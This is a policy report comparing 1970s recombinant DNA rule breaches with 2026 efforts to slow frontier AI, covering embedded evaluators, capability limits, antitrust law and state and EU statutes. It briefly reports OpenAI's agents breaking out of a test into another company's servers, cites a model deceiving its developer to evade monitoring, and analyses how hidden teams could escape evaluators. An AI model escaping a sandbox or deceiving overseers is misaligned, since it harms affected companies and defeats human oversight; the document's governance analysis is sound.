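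The rules therefore gave Genentech an advantage over university teams that wanted to clone the natural human gene. That seems fair, since the company had avoided a suspected hazard and not merely found a loophole. A rule that is stricter for riskier methods can encourage competitors to look for safer ones.

### Martin Cline's experiments abroad

Martin Cline, a division chief at the medical school of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), broke the rules deliberately. In May 1979 he asked a UCLA committee for permission to insert genes into the blood cells of people with inherited blood diseases. Four outside experts judged the experiment premature. In July 1980, before the committee had decided, Cline treated a 21-year-old woman in Israel and a 16-year-old girl in Italy, both of whom had one such disease, thalassaemia. UCLA rejected his proposal within days. Both patients later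 did well on other treatments.

Cline had also tried to avoid the recombinant DNA guidelines by promising UCLA that he would cut the DNA into fragments before using it. The guidelines did not cover fragments, though Cook-Deegan thinks the fragments were arguably more dangerous than recombinant DNA and less likely to help. Cline made a similar promise in Israel, then used recombinant DNA after all. Unlike in the case of Genentech's synthetic genes, the legal definition of recombinant DNA encouraged a scientist to propose a worse experiment.

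As at UCSF, rumours exposed the breach. They spread among blood researchers and reached NIH. An ethicist there telephoned Cline, who denied everything. NIH wrote to UCLA in September, and the Los Angeles Times published the story in October. UCLA asked Cline to step down temporarily as division chief, according to The Harvard Crimson's *UCLA to Investigate Geneticist* (1980). He later resigned from the post.

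The US rules applied even though the patients were abroad. UCLA had promised the government that its staff would get approval before doing any research that put people at risk. Cline had also used money that UCLA administered, and NIH had supported the early stages of the work. OpenAI had no comparable hold over Microsoft when Microsoft tested an unapproved model in India.

In the Departmental Appeals Board's *UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340* (1982), a review body in the US health department set out NIH's sanctions:

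- NIH withheld $162,283 in continued funding for one grant.
- Before each new study on people, Cline had to give NIH a written assurance, including proof of local approval, and wait for NIH to accept it.
- Before any recombinant DNA project that the guidelines covered, he needed approval from both the local biosafety committee and NIH.
- NIH sent its investigation report to every one of its institutes that funded him, and they attached conditions to his other grants.
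- NIH also gave the report to the reviewers of his future applications. Cook-Deegan says this lasted for three years.

Cook-Deegan also writes that NIH ended several grants, but the appeals decision records the ending of only one. That grant was for research on mice, and NIH had not yet awarded it when Cline treated the two patients. A funder can therefore punish a breach by ending a grant unrelated to it. Cline appealed, complaining that UCLA's committee had been slow, had lacked expertise and had not kept his proposal confidential. The Departmental Appeals Board did not accept a faulty review process as an excuse and upheld the sanctions in August 1982.

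Cook-Deegan calls the punishment "swift and fair". It was fair, but only UCLA acted quickly. NIH took 18 months to withhold the money. The damage to his reputation probably hurt Cline more than losing one grant, because other scientists had to approve his future funding. Biologists still recognised his name more than 15 years later.

### Voluntary compliance and relaxed rules

Many companies voluntarily submitted their recombinant DNA plans to NIH. Cook-Deegan thinks scientists followed the guidelines at first because they feared the hazards, and later because they understood that a breach could turn the public against the research.

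They also had reason to fear a law. By March 1977 members of Congress had introduced two bills to regulate the research, and 14 more followed over the next few years. *Letter from Norman J. Latker to Holders of HEW Institutional Patent Agreements* told university patent officials that an administration proposal would require scientists to register projects before starting them, whether their funding was public or private. Cambridge, Massachusetts, had temporarily banned the research, and other local governments had passed similar measures. NIH's director could warn unhappy scientists that Congress might impose something worse. A company developing a medicine also needed federal approval to sell it, so it had to avoid looking reckless.

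The evidence of compliance is weaker for companies than it is for universities. NIH could not inspect a company it did not fund, and private laboratories had no duty to report mistakes to it, so a small breach might never have come out. But no large number of companies used their freedom to do experiments that universities could not.

NIH started to relax the guidelines in December 1978 and amended them four more times in the next two years. A change in January 1980 loosened the rules for a bacterial strain that scientists used in about 80% of studies, according to the Congressional Research Service. By then researchers had shown that different species exchange genes in nature, and tests suggested that the weakened laboratory strains were safe. The benefits had also become easier to see once scientists cloned the genes for insulin and growth hormone. Scientists lobbied hard against a new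 law, and Congress never passed one.

The absence of accidents did not prove that the research was safe, because scientists had taken precautions and avoided the experiments they feared most. The tests were better evidence because they directly measured whether the bacteria could survive and spread their genes. It was reasonable both to start with strict rules and to relax them later, and NIH could do both without asking Congress to change a law.

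### What carries over to AI

NIH could enforce its rules because most university biologists needed its money. AI developers don't depend on any one funder in that way. Losing $162,283 hurt Cline, but Ilya Sutskever raised $1 billion within four months of founding Safe Superintelligence. The nearest equivalent to NIH is probably a supplier of chips or cloud computing, because almost every frontier developer needs one. It could require its customers to follow safety rules wherever they worked, as UCLA's agreements required of its staff. But suppliers earn money from large training runs and sometimes own part of the developer, as Microsoft does with OpenAI, so they have less reason than NIH had to cut anyone off.

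University laboratories were also easier to watch. Biologists published their methods, visited one another and knew roughly how long an experiment should take. Outsiders could request documents from NIH under the Freedom of Information Act, which does not apply to a private AI company's internal files. AI researchers gossip and change jobs, so rumours could still expose a breach, but an outsider would struggle to investigate further without access to the training records. Even in biology, it took a lawsuit to make the relevant notebooks and letters public.

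The biologists agreed to their pause two years before Genentech was founded, when there was no product to sell. Once companies were interested in insulin, Goodman hid the plasmid's name from Lilly within days of learning for certain that NIH had not certified the plasmid. The AI companies that called for a joint slowdown in 2026 already had billions of dollars in revenue and much more reason to cheat than the biologists had when they agreed to pause.

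Some of the biologists' methods would still work. AI developers could start with a short list of experiments to defer, have the people best able to run them sign first, and set dates for reviewing the list. A credible threat of legislation would help, as it did in 1977. Evidence about recombinant DNA became more reassuring within a few years, but reviews of the AI list might well lead to stricter rules. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into another company's servers.

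Cook-Deegan concludes that research moratoria generally work but that isolated individuals may violate them. Such breaches were tolerable in biology because Cline's endangered only two patients and UCSF's endangered nobody. But if one person published the weights of a dangerous AI model, everyone else's compliance would do little to limit the harm.

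## The 2026 calls by AI companies to slow down together

The biologists asked for a pause in 1974, and within two years the US government's main funder of medical research had turned their request into rules. People at the leading AI companies who called for a slowdown in 2026 had much less help. The US president rejected the idea, and competition law made it risky for the companies to agree on a slowdown among themselves. By December they had produced an open letter, several proposals and an agreement with the White House, but the only limits on the companies' pace were those that Anthropic and OpenAI had each set for themselves.

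### From the staff letter to the November statements

In July more than 1,300 employees of US frontier developers signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research behind their successors. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, read the letter as a request for the option of slowing down later rather than an immediate slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic both posted messages of support. Because the letter was a request to the government, it didn't commit the signatories or their employers to anything.

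Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he proposed that developers first give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states.

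Anthropic committed only to the first step. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised similar evaluators at OpenAI. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right" but made no commitments. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of its terms. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, to have an internal team check those controls, and to bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent directors receives reports from all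 of them. If companies follow this last term, it would fix a weakness that OpenAI had in 2022, when its directors heard about safety reviews mainly through the chief executive.

None of these terms limits how fast a company may develop its models. The Accord is also voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), so a company that ignored it would risk little more than its reputation. It creates no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Microsoft has its own superintelligence team but was not among the six companies.

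The proposals of 30 November were more ambitious. Amodei outlined a law that would cover every frontier developer, while Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for limits on how capable AI may become.

| Document | Whom it binds | What they must do | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff letter, July | Nobody | Nothing | Nothing |
| Amodei's essay, 12 September | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own promises | Admit embedded evaluators | Public criticism |
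| White House Accord, 29 September | Six companies, voluntarily | Keep internal controls, outside assessments and board oversight | No legal penalty |
| Amodei's outline of a law, 30 November | Nobody yet; all frontier developers if Congress passes it | Assess and test models, admit evaluators, and wait before using a new model to build the next | The government could block a model |
| OpenAI's statement, 30 November | Nobody yet | Stay below capability limits until safeguards are ready | Unspecified |

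### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access much like an employee's. Amodei took the idea from banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Those examiners work for a government that can punish the bank, whereas an AI evaluator can so far only report what it finds.

Anthropic announced its first arrangement on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture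 because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it.

METR may publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrow categories they agreed on in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. These terms seem to have taken some negotiation. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets.

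Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for evaluators, with METR alone in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier will see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions that they can challenge. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and in October it was talking to Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked in July.

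To keep evaluators independent, Anthropic requires them to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it for money or operations. METR also keeps its team of six separate, so that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the team has learned. These rules are sensible, but Anthropic still chose METR, whereas a bank can't choose its examiners. An evaluator that wants more such work has some reason not to be too difficult.

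METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's progress was an early test of the right to publish. METR was able to publish an embarrassing conclusion, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. But Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* describes complaints that the report lacked rigour, largely because Anthropic had insisted on heavy redactions. The author works at OpenAI and one of the critics he cites works at Google DeepMind, both competitors of Anthropic. Still, readers can't check the conclusion without seeing the data behind it, so they have to trust METR, which has seen more of the data than they have.

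OpenAI had moved more slowly. Apart from METR's short visit after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had still only promised to embed evaluators by mid-October, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. thezvi praises both companies for the commitment but thinks neither is giving evaluators full employee access, because both have intellectual property to protect.

### Whether evaluators would find a hidden team

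Six people can read only a small part of what a frontier developer produces. If each evaluator examined two projects a week, together they would cover 156 in a 13-week quarter. At a company with 1,000 projects, each project would have about a 16% chance of being examined that quarter. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs makes a similar complaint in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the evaluators to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, and he would treat their work as a pilot until Anthropic adds more evaluators.

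Even the 16% figure holds only if the project appears on a list. A team hiding from its own company's safety process would leave its work off the list or describe it as something harmless. Evaluators could notice chips that were busy for no recorded reason, and the compute accounts that Dean and Larsen proposed would help them do so. Otherwise, they would probably need someone to tell them about the project.

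Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks. These conversations may be more useful than access to any database. METR has also asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, so that an engineer could report a hidden project without going through a manager. However, OpenAI's dismissals in October will have made its staff more cautious.

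Embedded evaluators are therefore much better at checking a company that mostly wants to comply than at catching one that doesn't. If the company's leaders approved the hidden team, they could also steer the evaluators away from it. Evaluators at Anthropic can't see what happens at a partner company or spin-off unless that company lets them in too.

### Amodei's five principles

In June Amodei had already called for mandatory testing of advanced models for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. His November essay went further. Amodei based his outline of a law on five principles, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises:

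1. Developers would have to assess the risks of an advanced model before they trained it or used it internally.
2. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block any that it considered unsafe.
3. Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators.
4. A developer would wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before it used a powerful new model to help build a more advanced one.
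5. Developers would have to meet safety thresholds before they advanced their models further.

Independent auditors would check the risk assessments. Amodei also wants the law to be a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. He doesn't want compliance to protect a company from negligence lawsuits, so a victim could still go to court if the regulator did nothing.

Amodei's fourth principle, the most unusual, is a wait that would give people time to study each model before it contributed to the next one. He compares the wait to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons to keep the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away. A government agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic's own rule requires a wait of only 14 days, though The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports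 that the company may lengthen it.

A wait of 60 to 90 days could stretch a 90-day development cycle to between 150 and 180 days and slow progress by 40% to 50%. Anthropic's 14 days would stretch the same cycle to 104 days at most. A 50% slowdown would cancel the doubling that METR measured at Anthropic.

The law requiring the wait would need careful drafting. Anthropic's version begins when training ends, but developers save copies of a model throughout training, and a nearly finished copy may be almost as good as the final one. A team could extend the training run by a month and use last week's copy for its research. The law would also have to cover partners. If OpenAI had to wait 90 days but Microsoft could use the same weights to develop its own next model, the research would move to Microsoft.

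Some politicians think a slower pace is not enough. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban AI too powerful for people to control. A ban would avoid the problem of deciding when a slowdown should begin, but someone would still have to decide which models the ban covered before anyone had built one.

### OpenAI's capability limits

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman set out two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how much smarter AI becomes than people, which could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second is that developers should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, they would have to show that they can still monitor what their models do. Altman called the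 proposal "a high-level idea" in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces.

OpenAI would measure capability mainly by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. If *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*_N are the probabilities that it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

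log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N) / *N*.

A lower number means better prediction. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the measure on 22 November and published some of the company's figures. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of 37% and GPT-4 gave it 40%. A later model that scored 0.76 (47%) began solving open problems in mathematics. OpenAI expects further large changes between 0.68 and 0.70 (about 50%).

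Perplexity is an attractive measure because it depends on the model itself rather than the resources used to build it. Pachocki thinks AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027. A small company using such advances might build a dangerous model on few chips. That model would cross a perplexity threshold even though it fell below a compute threshold.

Pachocki admits that perplexity has several weaknesses as a measure. Developers test on different texts, so their scores are hard to compare, and OpenAI's figures come from tests on its private code. Perplexity also doesn't correspond to performance on particular tasks. Most seriously, a model can become more capable without predicting text any better, for example by reasoning step by step. A rival team could exploit this by improving a model's reasoning while keeping its perplexity within the limit. OpenAI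 would also use other evaluations, which this weakness makes necessary.

Someone would also have to administer the test. The scores would be harder to fake if an outside body kept a secret collection of text and ran every developer's models on it, but OpenAI's statement names no such body. Pachocki's earlier post also left open what the safety milestone would be and who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

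Amodei's plan is much closer to something a government could enforce, because it gives a public authority the power to block a model and prolong a wait. OpenAI has described a rule without saying who would apply it, though in June it argued for a federal role. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* points out that the US government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no company can match.

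### Google, Meta and the two governments

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, supported Amodei's September essay. Google then released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Google had agreed to controls and audits but not to a slower pace, so the releases broke no promise. They do show how little an expression of support restrains a company.

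Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the White House Accord a "significant positive step". He was praising the audits and internal controls, and did not mention slowing down.

Trump rejected a slowdown soon after Amodei's September essay, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Two weeks later he signed the Accord, which lets companies keep their pace. The Accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into law, but even then the law would require audits, not delay.

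China's reaction was hostile. The Global Times, a state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and protect an American monopoly. The accusation had some basis, since Amodei also supports tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China. The US and Chinese governments have since agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but gives them no way to verify that anyone has slowed down.

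### Companies that refuse, withdraw or never join

A company that slows down alone gives up part of a lead that is usually short. Amodei says even Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind the leading American ones. If a developer has a three-month lead and loses 90 days with each new model, a competitor that refuses to wait will catch up after one model. A 6-month lead over China would be gone after two such waits, and a 12-month lead after four. These are worst cases, because work continues during the wait, but they explain why Amodei wants a law that applies to everyone.

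The willing companies have few ways to put pressure on one that refuses. Amodei relies partly on recruitment. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. This probably works for practices that take little effort, such as publishing a risk report, but a competitor seems less likely to give up months of progress because it lost a few candidates.

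Nvidia is the one signatory of the Accord with real power over the others, since it sells chips to nearly all of them. The published terms don't make those sales depend on good behaviour. Nvidia earns more when its customers train more, so it would need a strong reason to turn one away.

A company that has joined can leave just as easily. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, nobody could hold it to the old text. If a company withdrew from an evaluator agreement, METR could at least tell the public that it had lost access. Developers could strengthen this deterrent by agreeing to give several months' notice and to let the evaluators publish a final report. A company that wanted to start a secret project would then have to give notice first or hide the project from evaluators already in the building.

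Neolabs are harder to include in a slowdown. None signed the Accord, and a law that covered only the most expensive models would not apply to most of them. If other companies slowed down for a year, a neolab could use that time to hire frustrated researchers and develop a better training method without breaking any agreement.

Private companies can't solve this by themselves. They can promise to slow down and show that they have done it, but they have no authority over a developer that refuses.

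### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

American competition law also limits what the willing companies may agree to do. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds, including agreements between competitors to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal whatever the reasons for them. For most others, courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that an agreement to slow AI development could fall into the stricter category, because competitors would be agreeing to give customers less, or to deliver it later.

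A good safety argument might not protect an agreement to slow down from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had stopped its members from bidding against one another on price, which the society said would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court answered that Congress had decided in favour of competition, and that the engineers could not defend their rule by arguing that competition itself was unsafe. AI developers would be making a similar argument if they defended their agreement on safety grounds.

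An agreement to punish an outsider would be at least as risky. If five developers and a chip supplier agreed not to sell compute to a neolab that ignored their limits, a court could treat this as a group boycott. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against fashion designers who had refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs, even though the designers believed the copying was wrong. The Court objected, among other things, that they had set up a private government for their industry, with its own rules and penalties. So competitors may not be able to agree to cut off an outsider's compute, even though that is the sanction a slowdown most needs.

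The first lawsuit came within nine days of Amodei's September essay. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), an Associated Press report dated 21 September, describes a claim that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development and might have harmed their paying subscribers. SpaceXAI is Musk's AI company. To win, the plaintiffs must prove an agreement. Chief executives who publicly praise the same essay have not necessarily made one, and each company is free to slow down on its own. Google's series of new models in the autumn would also make it harder to show that it had agreed to hold back.

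Even a weak antitrust case could discourage cooperation, because a successful private plaintiff can usually recover three times the damage. Amodei wrote in September that some forms of coordination would need government support, possibly through mediation or a waiver of antitrust restrictions. Trump's opposition makes that unlikely for now. An informal promise by the Justice Department not to sue wouldn't stop customers or state governments from suing, so the companies need Congress for reliable protection.

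The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives some antitrust protection to companies that carry out research or production jointly. Courts must weigh the benefits of a joint project instead of treating it as automatically illegal, and if the companies have notified the government, a plaintiff can recover only actual damages. The Act could cover joint research on monitoring AI, but it fits a slowdown badly because a promise to do less research is not a research project. It also protects organisations that set technical standards, but not the companies that take part in them, which is a problem for OpenAI's idea of common standards.

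Developers can still do a lot lawfully. Each can delay its own models, as Anthropic did, or admit evaluators without asking its competitors. Holland & Knight suggests that companies would be safer investing together in safety research while each decides its own timetable. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* reports that Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are already developing a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). Competitors may also lobby jointly for a law that restrains them all. If Congress passed Amodei's waiting period, developers wouldn't need an agreement with each other because the law would bind them all.

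### Whether the rules would protect incumbents

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, thinks such rules would let the leading developers "close the club behind them". He argues that they can afford many lawyers and would help write rules that suit them, which newcomers would then have to follow. He also complains that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* questions the timing, since Amodei asked for regulation 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading.

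The charge is fair for some of the proposals. Risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators cost money whatever a company's size. Hosting six evaluators and answering their questions is a small burden for a developer with 3,000 staff, but at a neolab of 60 people they would equal a tenth of the workforce.

The argument that slowing down would protect the leading companies from competitors is much less convincing for the waiting period. If the wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, the leader has to stop while newcomers can keep catching up. A capability limit would similarly hold the leaders in place while others closed the gap. The leaders would keep their customers and data centres but lose the advantage of having the best model. OpenAI says it wants many companies to succeed, and that shared standards should leave room for different technical approaches. Anyone hoping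 to lock out competitors would probably choose a licence that only large companies could obtain, which neither statement proposes.

Congress could reduce the burden on newcomers by exempting small developers or by paying for their evaluators. Paying for evaluators would be better, because an exemption based on size would help honest neolabs but would also let a team escape the rules by forming a company small enough to qualify.

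## Which laws reach a spin-off or a modified model

Three American states and the European Union have passed frontier AI laws that bind developers whether or not they have agreed to slow down. A law can attach duties to a model, in which case they apply to anyone who builds or modifies a similar one, or to a company, in which case they don't carry over when employees resign. The American laws cover developers based on their models' training compute, but most of the duties then depend on the company's revenue. Duties under the EU law depend mainly on the model.

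### California's SB 53

SB 53 came into force in January 2026. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, reproduces its text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. It counts as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same owner.

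Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a short report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report includes details such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use, but it need not discuss danger. The developer must also tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. One example is a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Developers must not mislead people about catastrophic risks, which the law defines as certain risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage.

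A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, manages the risks of using models internally, and protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders. It must summarise its risk assessments in its release reports and send the state a summary of any assessment of internal use, normally every three months.

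The duty to follow the framework gives a central safety process some legal backing. If a rival team inside the company breaks the framework, the company has broken the law, and the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But managers who side with the team can rewrite the framework, as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The penalty is also small, at most 0.2% of a year's revenue per violation for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold.

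### What New York and Illinois add

New York and Illinois use the same compute and revenue thresholds as California. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. Its maximum penalties for large developers are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois has the same maximum penalties, according to *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, a summary by the technology reseller Carahsoft.

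The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, adds a yearly audit. A large developer must hire an independent auditor starting in 2028 or 90 days after it first counts as large, whichever is later. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor sees unredacted documents, checks whether the developer has complied, and assesses its internal controls. The developer then publishes a redacted copy of the auditor's report. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required similar audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*. The final law only requires a large developer to describe its approach to outside assessment.

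Both states also require large developers to file a statement identifying their main owners, and to renew it when ownership of a frontier model changes. So the state should find out if a large developer sells a model to a new company run by former staff. The new company might have no duties of its own, though, because it bought the model and the laws define a frontier developer as someone who trains one.

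### The EU's AI Act

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain the rule. The provider, broadly the company that develops the model and offers it in the EU, must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties apply regardless of the company's revenue.

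The Commission can also use other criteria to designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. This is probably the closest any of the four laws comes to covering models based on capability itself. The Commission admits that training compute is an imperfect stand-in for what a model can do, but developers can estimate it fairly easily.

Under the EU AI Act, someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission judges this case by case but generally presumes it when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third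 of 10^25 FLOP for a model that posed systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for one that didn't, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The original provider can't use the one-third rule to avoid its duties. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that any later work the original provider does on its model, or has others do on its behalf, counts as work on the same model. A developer therefore remains responsible for a version made by one of its own teams or by a contractor, but a former team working for itself is a separate modifier.

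The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so even a spin-off with no revenue could be fined up to €15 million. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, a power that California and New York did not give their regulators.

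### Three examples

The table shows how the laws apply to a subsidiary, a spin-off and a modified model. The EU column assumes that the company offers the model in the EU.

| Example | California | New York and Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary of a large developer, training a model above 10^26 operations | All the duties of a large frontier developer | The same, with ownership statements in both states and audits in Illinois | All duties for a systemic-risk model |
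| Independent spin-off with no revenue, training at 2 × 10^26 operations | Short release report, incident reports, no misleading claims about catastrophic risk, protection for staff who report dangers | Much the same, but with 72 hours to report incidents | All duties for a systemic-risk model |
| Team that modifies a published model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, using more than 2 × 10^25 of its own | None while the total is 10^26 or less | None while the total is 10^26 or less | All systemic-risk duties, plus documentation of the modification |
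| The same team, using 2 × 10^25 operations or less | None | None | Normally none |

The subsidiary is a large frontier developer from the start, even if it earns nothing, because its parent's revenue counts. A developer therefore can't avoid the law by moving a rival team into a separate company. But the subsidiary could avoid the parent's restraint, because as a developer in its own right it can write its own framework with looser limits. The parent's compute doesn't count towards the threshold, though, so a subsidiary that trains only smaller models has none of these duties.

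Under SB 53, a partner company is an affiliate only if one company controls the other or they share an owner. The law does not define how much influence amounts to control. A large developer could probably buy a minority stake in a spin-off and supply it with chips without having its own revenue counted with the spin-off's.

The spin-off's training run is twice the American compute threshold and 20 times the European one. In California the spin-off has some duties but faces no penalty under SB 53 for neglecting most of them, because the law's penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. New York's main penalty clause has the same limit. California's Attorney General might use the state's general law on unfair business practices, which treats a breach of another law as a form of unfair competition.

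The spin-off's duties also depend on whether it releases its model. California requires the release report only when a developer makes a frontier model available to others for purposes other than developing or evaluating it. A spin-off that kept its model for its own research would not have to publish anything, and unlike a large developer, it would not have to send the state summaries of internal risk assessments. The EU would have little authority over it either, because the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market.

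The EU threshold for the modified model is 2 × 10^25 operations, a third of the 6 × 10^25 used to train the original. A team that used 3 × 10^25 operations for its modification would become the provider of a systemic-risk model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, its duties to document the training data and respect copyright would cover only the modification, but it would have all the systemic-risk duties and would have to notify the Commission. A team that used 10^24 operations would normally have none of these duties, even if it had removed the model's safeguards. If that team could not estimate the original compute, its threshold would fall to about 3.3 × 10^24, still more than three times what it used.

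American law is less clear. The team would have to add more than 4 × 10^25 operations, twice the European threshold, to bring the total above 10^26. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer partly by the compute that the person "has used, or intends to use". If this means only the person's own compute, a team that added 5 × 10^25 operations would have produced a frontier model, but neither the team nor the original developer would be a frontier developer.

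The opposite reading, that other people's compute counts, also has an odd result, because anyone who fine-tunes a published frontier model at home could become a frontier developer and have to issue a release report. The first reading seems more likely, because California's legislature wanted to avoid burdening small companies behind the frontier. That reading would leave nearly all forks outside the three state laws. Their makers would still have to follow any use restrictions in the original licence, though those would restrain them only if someone enforced them.

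### Protection for staff who report dangers

A spin-off or rival team can work for years without publishing anything, so regulators may depend on its staff to find out about it. SB 53 bars every frontier developer, large or small, from punishing certain employees who report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A confidentiality clause can't prevent such a report. The protection also covers reports of dangers from a frontier developer's smaller models, because this part of the law refers to general-purpose models of any size.

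An employee who sues for retaliation must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The employer then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report, for legitimate reasons. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and an appeal doesn't suspend that order. This relief may matter more than damages several years later to someone with a family and a mortgage.

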